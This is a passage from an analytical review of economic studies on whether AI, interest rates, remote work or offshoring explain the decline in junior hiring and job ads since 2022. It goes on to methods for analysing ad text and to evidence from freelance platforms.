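In *You're (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau paper, Tucker tested the interest-rate explanation more directly by estimating how US industries responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Employment, hiring and departures were not especially sensitive to these changes in industries with high AI exposure. Tucker's upper estimate is that monetary policy explains a quarter of the 12-percentage-point relative fall in early-career employment, which would leave about 9 points to other causes.

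The true effect of interest rates could be larger than a quarter, because the calculation covers only unexpected changes up to 2023. It leaves out any part of the 2022 increases that investors and employers expected, even though that part also made borrowing more expensive.

Monetary policy does not explain the sudden drop in early-career hires when ChatGPT was released. The drop included hires to replace people who had left, and early-career hiring also fell relative to the hiring of older workers in the same industries. Tucker found the link between exposure to AI and weaker early-career hiring across most sectors, so a slump in technology is unlikely to be the only cause.

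An immediate drop is also hard to explain by AI, since so few firms were ready to use it. Employers may have paused junior hiring while they worked out what AI could do. Or something else may have caused the drop, such as the mass layoffs that large technology companies began in late 2022. Tucker's more demanding comparisons also show that some trends changed earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and the paper considers remote work as a possible reason.

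### Unemployment before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits in each month from January 2015 to October 2025. In the groups most exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been the cause, the risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted the technology.

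They also used an algorithm to find the months in which the level of risk changed. It picked April 2022 in all five exposure groups. The three most exposed groups changed again in spring 2023, but towards flat or falling risk.

These dates are inexact because the algorithm had to leave at least twelve months between changes. It also picked April 2020 and April 2021, so the next change could not come before April 2022, and this ruled out a further one in November 2022. The early start does not depend on the algorithm, because it is visible in the claims figures themselves.

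Frank and colleagues then related the risk to the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. Workers in exposed occupations are normally less likely to claim benefits than others. The estimates imply that the gap depends on the interest rate, *r*, in per cent:

*log₁₀(risk in a fully exposed occupation ÷ risk in an unexposed one) = −0.467 + 0.075 × r*

The risk in the exposed occupation is 66% lower at an interest rate of zero but only 19% lower at 5%, so rising rates could account for most of the advantage that exposed workers lost. When Frank and colleagues left this link out of the model, exposed occupations appeared to deteriorate significantly after ChatGPT, but the effect disappeared once they included it.

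This does not establish that interest rates were responsible, because the period of high rates almost coincides with the period since ChatGPT's release. The rate was above 3% in only two of the 95 months before December 2022. In a model that includes both, the estimated effect of one can easily include the effect of the other. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any study that dates AI's effect to November 2022 has the same problem. Their own interest-rate estimate may also include some effect of AI.

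Unemployment claims are also a poor measure of the reduced hiring that job ads are supposed to reveal. If AI leads firms to hire fewer beginners, many of the people affected will never have had a job that entitled them to claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also under-represented in better-paid jobs, which suggests that the market for graduates was weak in general.

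When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, as in earlier years. Without that limit, 2023 and 2024 graduates who entered exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates. This seemed to implicate AI, but the data covered less time after graduation for these two classes than for earlier ones.

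They also cite a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do revised their view of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans. This makes it a little less likely that the sudden drop in Tucker's data came from employers anticipating AI. Frank is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which helped fund the research, and Microsoft, like Google, sells AI.

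### The end of the hiring boom

US ads for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Frank and colleagues suggest two reasons other than interest rates, but they do not test either. The first is that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the second is that a tax change made developers more expensive. From 2022, US firms had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once.

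The starting point used to measure a decline in job ads matters especially after a boom. If ads rise from 100 to 180 and then return to 100, they have fallen by 44% from the peak, but demand is no lower than before the boom. Researchers can check whether a decline only reverses the boom by comparing recent ads with those from before the pandemic.

The British figures from Henseke and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. They compare an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking with one a quarter of the way up. The more exposed occupation's new ads, relative to the other's, were 0.24 to 0.31 log points higher in 2017–19 than in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.15 lower after ChatGPT's release. Its relative number of ads therefore fell to about a third below the pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal after a boom cannot explain. But more than half of that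 fall had happened by autumn 2020, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

The US tax change cannot explain much of what happened in other countries. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that the junior share of new hires began falling in late 2022 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and reached 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. A common cause is more likely, but it could be rising interest rates, remote work or AI, since all four countries experienced all three.

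### Why remote work is hard to separate from AI

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback, with the largest gains for younger and newer staff. If working from home makes beginners slower to train, employers have more reason to hire experienced workers.

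The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do on a computer at home are also jobs that AI can help with. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two in Britain, which leaves few jobs that rate high on one measure and low on the other. If each measure divided 100 occupations into a high half and a low half, a correlation that strong would put 91 in the same half on both. Only the other nine would help to separate the two effects, and anything unusual about those nine could change the answer.

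The British result similarly depends on how remote work is treated. In the same comparison of a more exposed occupation with a less exposed one, new ads for the more exposed one fell by about 13% after 2022. When Henseke and colleagues allowed occupations suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, the estimate became a 10% rise, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate was a significant rise with exposure scores from seven of the nine AI models they used, and a very small fall with scores from the other two. The British ads therefore cannot settle whether AI reduced demand, and they do not establish that remote work did.

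Lambert and Schindler used a larger dataset of 407 million ads and 243 million hires from the four countries. They studied the junior share of hires and the share of ads that asked for no more than three years' experience. Across occupations in their US-style codes, AI exposure and remote work had a rank correlation of 0.77. The table gives the change in the junior share of hires, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

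| | Each measure alone | Both measures together |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

The measures of remote work and AI appear to have similar effects when each is tested alone. With both in the regression, most of the remote work effect remains and most of the AI effect disappears. For ads, the AI estimate changes sign. The results were similar when Lambert and Schindler left out computer occupations, so layoffs in technology do not seem to explain them.

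Lambert and Schindler also looked at what employers actually did. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted their hiring and ads away from juniors by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work. This is better evidence than an occupational score, but firms that offered remote work early may also have adopted AI early. They acknowledge that no comparable measure of actual AI adoption is available.

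The two scores also differ in quality, because the remote work score comes from arrangements that employers offered, while the AI score is a judgement of what the technology could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that these would rarely produce their result by chance. The simulation does not address the more basic problem that AI cannot always replace workers in the jobs exposed to it.

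Their result is also about the mix of junior and senior jobs, not the total number of ads. Remote work could explain why employers now prefer experienced staff without explaining why ads for exposed occupations fell overall.

The best counter-evidence comes from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) used it in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, whose latest revision includes data up to June 2026. They rated how much each occupation's exposure grew as AI advanced from chatbots to agents. For each standard deviation of that growth, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% over three years. Controlling for changes in remote work since 2023 made almost no difference to this estimate, and also controlling for the level of remote work reduced it by at most half.

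The fall was also larger in recent periods, at 3% to 5% over the three years to 2025 and 8% over the three years to 2026. Remote work became widespread in 2020 and 2021, so its effect should be levelling off by now. Dominski and colleagues found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022. They do not claim to show a causal effect, and their results measure employment rather than job ads. Even so, the results make it hard to treat remote work as the whole explanation.

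Remote work and AI may be linked rather than competing explanations. The Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate written tasks that a machine could read. A task that a manager already assigns in writing to someone at home is easier to hand to AI. If so, a regression that controls for remote work may mistakenly remove some of AI's effect, because AI would have the most effect in the jobs that remote work had made easier to hand to it. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that use AI equally but differ in how remote their teams were beforehand.

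### Offshoring

None of these studies tests offshoring directly, although if someone can do a job from home in Ohio, someone else may be able to do it from an office in India. Junior hiring weakened in all four countries that Lambert and Schindler studied, so employers cannot simply have moved the work from one of them to another, but they could have moved it to countries where labor is cheaper.

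Job ads could help test whether offshoring explains a decline in hiring, because Lightcast collects them in many countries. Researchers could compare how multinational employers' ads for the same occupation change at home and abroad. If a bank cut 100 ads for analysts in New York and added 90 in Bangalore, offshoring would be the obvious explanation. If it cut ads in both cities, AI or a general slowdown would be more likely. The main obstacle is that Lightcast's coverage abroad has grown, which could make ads there appear to increase even if employers posted no more of them.

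### The pattern over time

Timing is the most practical way to separate the causes, because it does not require a perfect score for each occupation.

| Cause | When hiring should weaken | What should happen later | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | During 2022 | Recovery some time after the cuts that began in September 2024 | US ads for exposed jobs fell from spring 2022, and ads for developers were growing again by 2026 |
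| End of over-hiring | From the peak in early 2022 | No further fall once ads reach their old level | US ads for developers peaked on time, but British ads for exposed jobs fell well below their old relative level |
| Remote work | From 2020 or 2021 | A lasting shift towards experienced staff that stops growing | US ads shifted away from juniors in 2021–22 |
| Offshoring | Gradually, as remote work spread | More ads from the same employers abroad | Not tested |
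| AI | After November 2022 | A gap that grows as AI improves and more firms use it | The gap in youth employment has grown since 2024, but studies disagree about the gap in ads |

AI did not cause the fall in job ads during 2022. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom both fit the timing, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Remote work is the best explanation for the early shift from junior to senior ads, which Cerina and colleagues also dated to 2021 and 2022.

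AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 onward. By then, SIEPR notes, the models were much better and more firms were using them. The growing gap in youth employment fits this timing. The evidence from job ads is mixed, since the gap the New York Fed measured stopped growing after 2023, while the one the World Bank measured kept widening.

Trends may now differ between occupations. SIEPR also reports that over the year to mid-2026, ads for software developers grew faster than ads for other occupations. Falling interest rates and the end of the correction after over-hiring would be expected to have this effect, although AI could also have made software cheap enough to increase demand for it. In Dominski and colleagues' data, by contrast, most of the fall in young workers came from office support and customer service, and technical occupations contributed little. If ads for clerks and customer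 service agents keep falling while ads for developers recover, interest rates and the end of the technology boom will not easily explain the difference.

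## Reading the text of the ads

Counting ads doesn't show how the surviving jobs have changed. Suppose an insurer advertises for 50 claims assistants every year. In 2022 it wants school-leavers who can summarise documents and draft letters. By 2025 AI does the drafting, and the insurer wants people with three years' experience who can settle disputes with customers. It still places 50 ads under the same job title, so a count shows no change, but school-leavers can no longer get the job. To detect changes like this, researchers have to analyse the text of the ads.

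### Turning text into data

The simplest method is to search for keywords. Lightcast's software picks out the skills in each ad and labels them as specialised, such as Python, or common, such as communication. It also records the years of experience an employer requires. Keyword searches need little computing power, so researchers can run them on hundreds of millions of ads, and anyone can see why an ad matched.

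The results depend on the keyword list. Westby and colleagues used Lightcast's list of 110 terms to count software ads that required AI skills. The list includes sorting algorithms and interactive kiosks but not ChatGPT or prompt engineering, so the count could miss ads for developers who would use AI in their daily work.

A keyword also gives little indication of what the employer wants. "Copilot" may mean a Microsoft product or someone who flies a plane. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) therefore combines keywords with a language model to find "GenAI integrator" ads, in which a firm recruits someone to bring generative AI into its own work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the keywords matched 603,152 of 198.8 million US ads. The language model then read the matches and rejected nearly four in five, leaving 131,845 integrator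 ads.

Language models can also extract tasks that no list anticipates. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang used two models to score each ad for AI exposure:

1. Llama 3.1, a small language model, lists three to ten tasks that the worker would do, using only what is in the ad.
2. It matches each task to a group of skills that Lightcast found in the ad. Tasks matched to specialised skills count double.
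3. GPT-5 nano sorts the tasks into the three exposure categories behind the beta score.
4. The ad's score is calculated in the same way as beta, using these task weights.

For example, one ad for a technical consultant had seven specialised tasks and one common task, with a total weight of 15. Two of the specialised tasks, with a combined weight of 4, needed added software, and the rest were directly exposed. The ad's score was (11 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 15, or 0.87. The average across all ads was 0.40.

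Unlike a score for a whole occupation, this score can differ between two ads for the same occupation and can change as employers rewrite their ads. The same model rated ads from 2021 and 2025, so improvements in AI between those years should not affect the comparison.

### Checking the extraction

The most direct way to check the software is to have people read a random sample of ads and compare their answers with its output. Wang and colleagues instead averaged their scores by occupation and found a high correlation with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. This supports their broad ranking of occupations, but it doesn't show that the method can detect changes within an occupation, which is the main reason for using it. A model that gave every programming ad a score of 0.7, whatever its text, could also produce a high correlation.

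A better test would be to rewrite a sample of ads in a different style without changing the duties. If the scores changed, the method would be measuring style as well as work.

About 36% of software ads state no experience requirement, and Westby and colleagues leave these out of their main analysis. As a check, they trained a statistical model on ads that do state one and used it to classify the rest as junior or senior. The model classified 74% of the ads in a test sample correctly. Random errors at that rate would make any real difference between two groups of equal size look about half as large.

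A larger problem is that the model's inputs include the month and year of the ad. Among ads with a stated requirement, senior jobs became more common after ChatGPT's release. The model could have learned that later ads are more senior and applied this to ads without a stated requirement, so it is not surprising that both sets show the same shift.

Hosseini and Lichtinger classed a firm as an AI adopter if it had placed at least one integrator ad, then searched for AI keywords in workers' LinkedIn descriptions of their own jobs. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions with such a keyword rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The wide gap suggests that integrator ads identify firms where people use AI more, even though workers may mention AI because it is fashionable and only 42% of jobs had any description.

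### Different jobs or different tasks

The average exposure of job ads can fall because employers advertise different jobs or because they change the tasks in the same jobs. Wang and colleagues separated the two by grouping ads into cells, each a combination of occupation, industry and seniority. They used a method called a Kitagawa decomposition:

*change in average exposure = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × E₀ + Σ w₀ × (E₁ − E₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (E₁ − E₀)*

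Here *w* is a cell's share of all ads, *E* is its average exposure, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods. The first sum is the effect of advertising different jobs, with each job's tasks held fixed. The second is the effect of rewriting tasks, with the mix of jobs held fixed. The third is the interaction when a cell's share and exposure both change.

Suppose there are only two types of job.

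| | Share of ads before | Share of ads after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Technician | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average exposure | | | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Average exposure falls by 0.08. The change in the mix of jobs contributes (−0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.04, and the rewriting of the analyst job contributes 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. These add up to −0.09, which overstates the fall because the second calculation uses the original 50% share of analyst ads, although that share has dropped to 40%. The interaction, (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01, corrects for this.

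Wang and colleagues applied the formula to 9.4 million Lightcast ads, a 5% sample of US ads from January 2021 to June 2025, with 2021 as the starting point. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts in which jobs were advertised accounted for 52% of the change, rewritten tasks for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for 8.5%.

Wang and colleagues calculated these percentages by ignoring plus and minus signs, adding up the size of each component over eight quarters, and dividing by the total for all three. The percentages are therefore not shares of the net fall. In the example above, the same calculation gives 40%, 50% and 10%, even though the interaction made the fall smaller.

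The fall was also small, from an average exposure of 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. If every ad had ten equally important tasks, that would be like replacing one directly exposed task with an unexposed one in about one ad in seven. The fall was not steady. Exposure was 0.018 below its 2021 level in the third quarter of 2023, only 0.006 below it a year later, and 0.020 below it in the second quarter of 2025.

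The shift to different jobs adds little to what counts of ads already show. In a separate analysis, changes in the mix of occupations explained about 90% of the part of the fall that Wang and colleagues could attribute to known features of the jobs. The shift also has the same competing explanations as the counts. Among ads for senior jobs, the move away from exposed jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed each industry separately, so an industry-wide slump in finance or technology does not explain the shift, but uneven cuts within an industry could.

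The rewritten tasks are more suggestive of AI, because employers have no obvious reason to remove drafting from a job description when interest rates rise. The change due to rewritten tasks was close to zero until mid-2023 and then grew, which also fits the spread of AI in offices.

However, the ads may have changed more than the jobs. Employers were starting to write ads with AI at about the same time, and Wiles and Horton found that AI drafts are more generic. If "write the weekly sales report" becomes "work with colleagues to deliver results", the model will detect fewer tasks exposed to AI even though the job hasn't changed.

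The cells are also broad. Lightcast's default label, intermediate, covers 87% of the sampled ads. Ads for analysts with one year's experience may be in the same cell as ads for those with five. If firms stopped posting the first kind but kept posting the second, the formula would count the change as rewritten tasks, though no employer rewrote anything. Rewriting accounted for 45% of the change among intermediate ads, compared with 24% among senior ads and 18% among junior ones, as one would expect if some of it were miscounted in this way. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by following ads from the same employer for the same job title.

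### Higher requirements for software developers

Westby and colleagues compared US ads for software developers in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release, counting an ad as junior if it required three years' experience or less and senior if it required four or more. Junior ads fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. The event study shows little sign of a trend before the release. Cerina and colleagues, by contrast, dated the wider gap between junior and senior ads to 2021 and 2022.

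To test whether all junior technical hiring had weakened, they compared developers with other computer and mathematical occupations. The fall in junior ads relative to senior ones was 11–13% larger for developers. But in the same regressions, junior ads also fell in the other occupations, by about 14% relative to senior ones, so much of the decline was common to computing jobs. AI may still have caused this shared decline, since web developers and data scientists are also highly exposed to it.

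The two sets of estimates are hard to reconcile. If junior ads fell by 14% in computing generally and by a further 11–13% for developers, the total fall for developers should be about 25%, well above the main estimate. The samples may differ, but the paper does not explain the gap.

Mechanical engineers provide another comparison, because their work requires similar qualifications but is less exposed to AI. Ads for junior mechanical engineers showed no clear break when ChatGPT came out. This is weak evidence, because the monthly estimates vary so much that a 14% fall might not have stood out.

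Employers also asked for more experience. The average requirement in software ads rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Westby and colleagues calculated what the average would have been if only the mix of job titles had changed, and then if only the requirements within each title had changed. The change in the mix alone would have raised the average by about 0.01 years, and the higher requirements within titles would have raised it by about 0.35. A small interaction between the two changes accounts for the difference from the total.

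They conclude that employers raised their requirements for similar jobs. That is plausible, but the average experience requested under a title can also rise because employers withdraw junior ads. Suppose there are 100 ads for a "software engineer", half asking for two years' experience and half for six, so the average is four years. If employers withdraw 20 of the junior ads and change nothing else, the average rises to 4.5 years. "Software engineer" is a common title at all levels of experience, so part of the increase within titles may be the same fall in junior ads, measured differently.

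In either case beginners have fewer jobs to apply for. Better training might still help graduates get hired if employers want more from each recruit, but if employers need fewer juniors, it mainly changes who gets the remaining jobs.

Westby and colleagues also looked at which skills employers wanted, and junior ads declined even when they required AI skills. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior software ads that required an AI or machine-learning skill fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by 9%. Westby and colleagues report these falls as 86.1% and 10.3%, apparently because they divided by the later number of ads instead of the earlier one.

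There is weaker evidence that the remaining junior jobs shifted towards problem solving and communication. For each skill, Westby and colleagues calculated what share of the ads requiring it were junior, then compared the share in November 2023 with a forecast that extended a straight line from the 13 months before ChatGPT. For interpersonal communication, the forecast had fallen to zero, so the whole actual share of 21% counted as an increase. For problem solving, the share was 17% against a forecast of 13%. A gap that small could easily come from extending a short trend too far.

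A Chinese study described in the review *AI and jobs* compared ads from just before and just after ChatGPT's release, and also found a shift towards skills such as creativity and problem solving. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China at the time, so a sudden effect on employers there would be surprising, and something else may have contributed.

### When applicants are plentiful

Employers often raise their requirements when many people are looking for work. An employer with 200 applicants can ask for five years' experience and still fill the job, while one with five applicants may have to accept a beginner. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it by Modestino, which found that firms raised their requirements within the same occupations when the labour market was weak and lowered them when it tightened.

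Developers were easier to find by 2023. The number of ads in the main software sample fell by 58% in the year to October 2023, although the sample exaggerates the fall because it leaves out small groups of ads. Employers could be expected to ask for more experience after such a fall, with or without AI.

Comparing junior and senior ads does not remove this problem, because a surplus of applicants affects the two differently. A firm that can hire someone with five years' experience for a little more than a graduate's salary has less reason to advertise for graduates. Comparing the occupation with others helps only if applicants became equally plentiful in those occupations.

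Degree requirements offer only a weak test, even though employers with many applicants can also insist on a degree. The share of software ads that asked for one hardly changed, from 55% in October 2022 to 54% a year later. But there was little room for an increase, because about 42% of ads mentioned no education at all and nearly all the rest already required a degree.

A better test is whether requirements fall as hiring recovers. They should fall if employers raised them because applicants were plentiful, and stay high if AI has permanently taken over the simpler work. Ads for developers have been growing again, so researchers could now repeat the calculation. It would also help to measure requirements in jobs that lost as many ads as software did but where AI is little use. Until someone does this, rising requirements are stronger evidence of a harder market for beginners than of AI causing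 it.

### Firms that recruit people to install AI

Most studies assume that AI affected every exposed occupation from November 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead date each firm's adoption from its first ad for a GenAI integrator. About 30 firms a month placed their first such ad before 2023, compared with 456 in August 2023 and 574 in March 2025. By then, the sample included 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of firms but 16% of employment.

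They tested directly whether AI had changed what junior staff do. From a sample of 1,000 firms, they took 355,013 ads and matched each to standard O\*NET tasks. A search program proposed the 50 closest tasks for each ad, and GPT-4o mini chose the ones the job really required. They then measured how the share of ads containing each task changed after ChatGPT's release, relative to the average of the two periods:

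*change = 2 × (share after − share before) ÷ (share after + share before)*

A task that appeared in 20% of ads before and 15% after would have a change of −29%. In junior ads, the change was about 4 percentage points lower at adopters than at other firms for each additional standard deviation of a task's exposure. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 points. Senior ads showed no such fall.

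This is better evidence of rewritten jobs than the national decomposition, because it compares tasks within the same occupation at the same firm. Adopters may be quicker to write their ads with AI, but that should have changed senior ads too. The main weakness is that the result for junior ads is significant only at the 10% level, so it needs repeating with more firms.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior staff were taking over work that seniors used to do. Such a shift could in principle have made up for the tasks juniors lost, because experiments often find that AI helps less experienced workers most.

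Junior employment at adopters also fell, by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment showed no matching fall. This need not conflict with Liu and Webber's finding that firms recruiting for AI skills did not cut their total ads, since a firm can hire fewer juniors and more seniors.

Adopters are unusual firms, which makes them hard to compare with others. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About 52% were in information or professional services, compared with 22% of the others, and 47% of their junior staff worked in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22% elsewhere. Firms like these hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back.

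Hosseini and Lichtinger partly addressed this. They compared junior and senior staff within the same firm, which removes anything that affects both equally, and allowed each group its own trend in each industry. They also tested whether junior employment at adopters reacted differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found no evidence that it did. But a firm that had hired too many graduates in 2021 could still have cut back on graduates in particular, whether or not it adopted AI.

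Firms that adopt generative AI may also have changed their remote-work policies. Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) measures adoption by the share of a firm's ads that mention generative AI. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper as evidence that adopters reduced their share of remote jobs after ChatGPT's release. So the effects of remote work and AI could be hard to separate even at the firm level.

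Timing is another problem. About 30 firms a month were placing their first integrator ad, so only around 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022, yet junior employment in the group as a whole began to fall in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, but they cannot test this with their data.

Measuring time from each firm's own first integrator ad gave a more convincing result. Adopters and other firms did not differ significantly in the two years before the ad. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was down 8% after two years. A general slump in technology would not normally line up with a different date at each firm. But a firm may recruit an integrator as part of a reorganisation that already includes hiring fewer juniors, in which case the ad marks the timing of the reorganisation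 more than that of AI's effect.

The measure also misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without an integrator. Counting these firms as non-adopters probably makes the estimated effect too small. The approach draws heavily on *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), who also studied earlier forms of AI. They found that between 2010 and 2023, demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, firms that became more productive also hired elsewhere, so their total employment changed little.

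### The mix of jobs that firms advertise

*Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), by Khosravi and Liu, uses 77.8 million LinkUp ads from 186 countries. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, they found that firms changed the kinds of work they hired for more than how much they hired. The firms most exposed to AI cut the share of jobs easiest to automate and shifted the remaining jobs towards communication, judgement and less routine work.

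That summary seems to understate the fall in hiring. LinkUp also reports that, in advanced economies, exposed firms became more than 10 percentage points less likely to advertise any job in a given quarter after ChatGPT's release. The firms cut the number of ads first, and the mix changed later. This order is consistent with a general slowdown followed by adaptation to AI, but firms responding to AI alone might also pause hiring first and redesign jobs afterwards.

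LinkUp, which sells the data, also reports that US ads tagged as entry-level fell by about 70%, from over 60,000 in early 2022 to under 20,000 in early 2026. But this count depends heavily on how ads are labeled. LinkUp had 7 to 9 million ads live at any time, so even at the peak fewer than 1% had the tag. Most ads for jobs open to beginners evidently don't have it, and employers may have stopped using the phrase. The number was also back in the mid-50,000s in 2024, so most of the fall came well after ChatGPT's release.

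Fashionable job titles can also inflate the numbers. The number of ads that mention a "forward-deployed engineer" or "architect", someone who works inside a customer's business to set up software, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000, mostly within a year. Palantir, a data company, created the role in the mid-2000s, and AI companies have recently adopted it. Some of these jobs are surely new, but others may be renamed consulting or engineering jobs. Comparing the tasks in these ads with those in older ads for software consultants would help estimate how many are new.

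## Using freelance platforms as a faster signal

An ordinary job covers many tasks, so if AI takes over several of them, the employer may still advertise for someone to do the rest. A post on a freelance platform such as Upwork or Fiverr is often for a single task, such as writing a set of product descriptions or repairing a website. If AI can do the whole task, the client has no reason to post it. Researchers found falls in freelance work within months of ChatGPT's release, but it is much less clear that these falls predicted anything about ordinary jobs.

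### Why freelance work might react first

A client who switches to AI can simply not post the next project, without having to dismiss anyone or reorganise a team. An employee is harder to replace. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who ran one of the earliest freelance studies, point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that employees also go to meetings, deal with clients and manage people. So a firm may keep the position even if AI does much of the work.

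Freelance contracts also end quickly. Suppose a third of the projects under way finish each week, and clients start posting 8% fewer new ones. After four weeks, the amount of work under way has fallen by 6.4%, four-fifths of the eventual drop. If 3% of a company's staff leave each month, the same 8% cut in hiring takes more than four years to reduce its staff by 6.4%. A fall in posts therefore gives freelancers almost no warning, because their work disappears at nearly the same time. It is useful as an early signal only if ordinary employment in the same kinds of work falls later.

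Platforms also record the bids, the price and whether the client hired anyone, so researchers can see which posts led to contracts. Nearly all the work is remote, whether or not AI can do it. This removes one of the main difficulties with ordinary ads, where the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly the ones people can do from home, making it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

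### The first results

Four early studies compared the period before ChatGPT with roughly the first six to nine months after it. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) followed individual freelancers on Upwork. The other three studies counted posts on large, unnamed platforms. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) used posts from July 2021 to July 2023. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) used more than 3 million posts, and *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the World Bank's) used 1.6 million.

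| Study | Exposed work | Comparison group | Relative change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Copyediting, proofreading and other text-heavy services | Fields such as data entry, video editing and administrative services | 2% fewer new contracts and 5% lower earnings a month |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing, software and engineering | Data entry, audio and video | 21% fewer posts |
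| Teutloff and colleagues | 12 groups of skills that AI could replace, mostly writing and translation | 45 groups that AI hardly affected | 24% fewer posts |
| Liu and colleagues | Types of work with above-median exposure | Types of work with below-median exposure | 20% fewer posts and 27% less paid to freelancers |

The three figures for posts are close. (Liu and colleagues' 22.1% is a log coefficient, −0.221, read directly as a percentage.) The 2% fall in contracts is much smaller, probably because contracts and posts measure different things. In a 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues note that clients may award as few as 25% of posts, so many of the lost posts might never have led to a contract. They also argue that records of individual freelancers can miss people who gave up and left. But the explanation about unawarded posts doesn't fit every platform, since Liu and colleagues found that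 payments to freelancers fell more than posts did.

The 21% figure is at the upper end of what Demirci and colleagues' data support. In the draft, two of their four methods gave a fall of about 16%. Their main method gave falls of 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering, though the engineering result was not statistically significant. The regression has almost 40,000 observations but covers only six kinds of work, three in each group. If clients cut back on websites in 2023 because technology companies were short of money, that alone could have moved the average.

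AI is a more convincing cause here than it is for ordinary ads, for several reasons. In all three studies of posts, exposed work and comparison work moved roughly in parallel until ChatGPT came out. Posts also fell further in the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with the word "ChatGPT". Image generators allowed a partial repeat of the test, because they came out some months before ChatGPT and threatened different freelancers. Hui and colleagues found losses of the same size among those freelancers, and Demirci and colleagues found 17% fewer posts for image work. However, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image generators on the platform they studied.

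In the most detailed study, Teutloff and colleagues used GPT-4o and their own judgement to sort 116 groups of skills by whether AI could replace the freelancer, help an expert work faster or have little effect. Posts for writing companies' "About Us" pages fell by 59% relative to unaffected work, and posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Posts for machine learning rose by 24%, and those for AI chatbots nearly tripled. One co-author, Pamela Mishkin, worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

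They also split the posts by how long the client expected the project to last, and here the results bear directly on ordinary employment.

| Expected length of project | Relative fall in posts for replaceable work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | 25% |
| 3–9 weeks | 13% |
| 9–18 weeks | 11% |
| 18–52 weeks | 6% |

Only the fall for the shortest projects was statistically significant. Contracts that more closely resembled jobs showed less sign of having been replaced by AI.

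### Experienced freelancers and changes of field

In payroll data, employment has fallen most among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, but this pattern did not appear in freelance work that AI could replace. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts seeking novices for replaceable work fell by 17% and posts seeking veterans fell by 26%, although the difference is within the margin of error.

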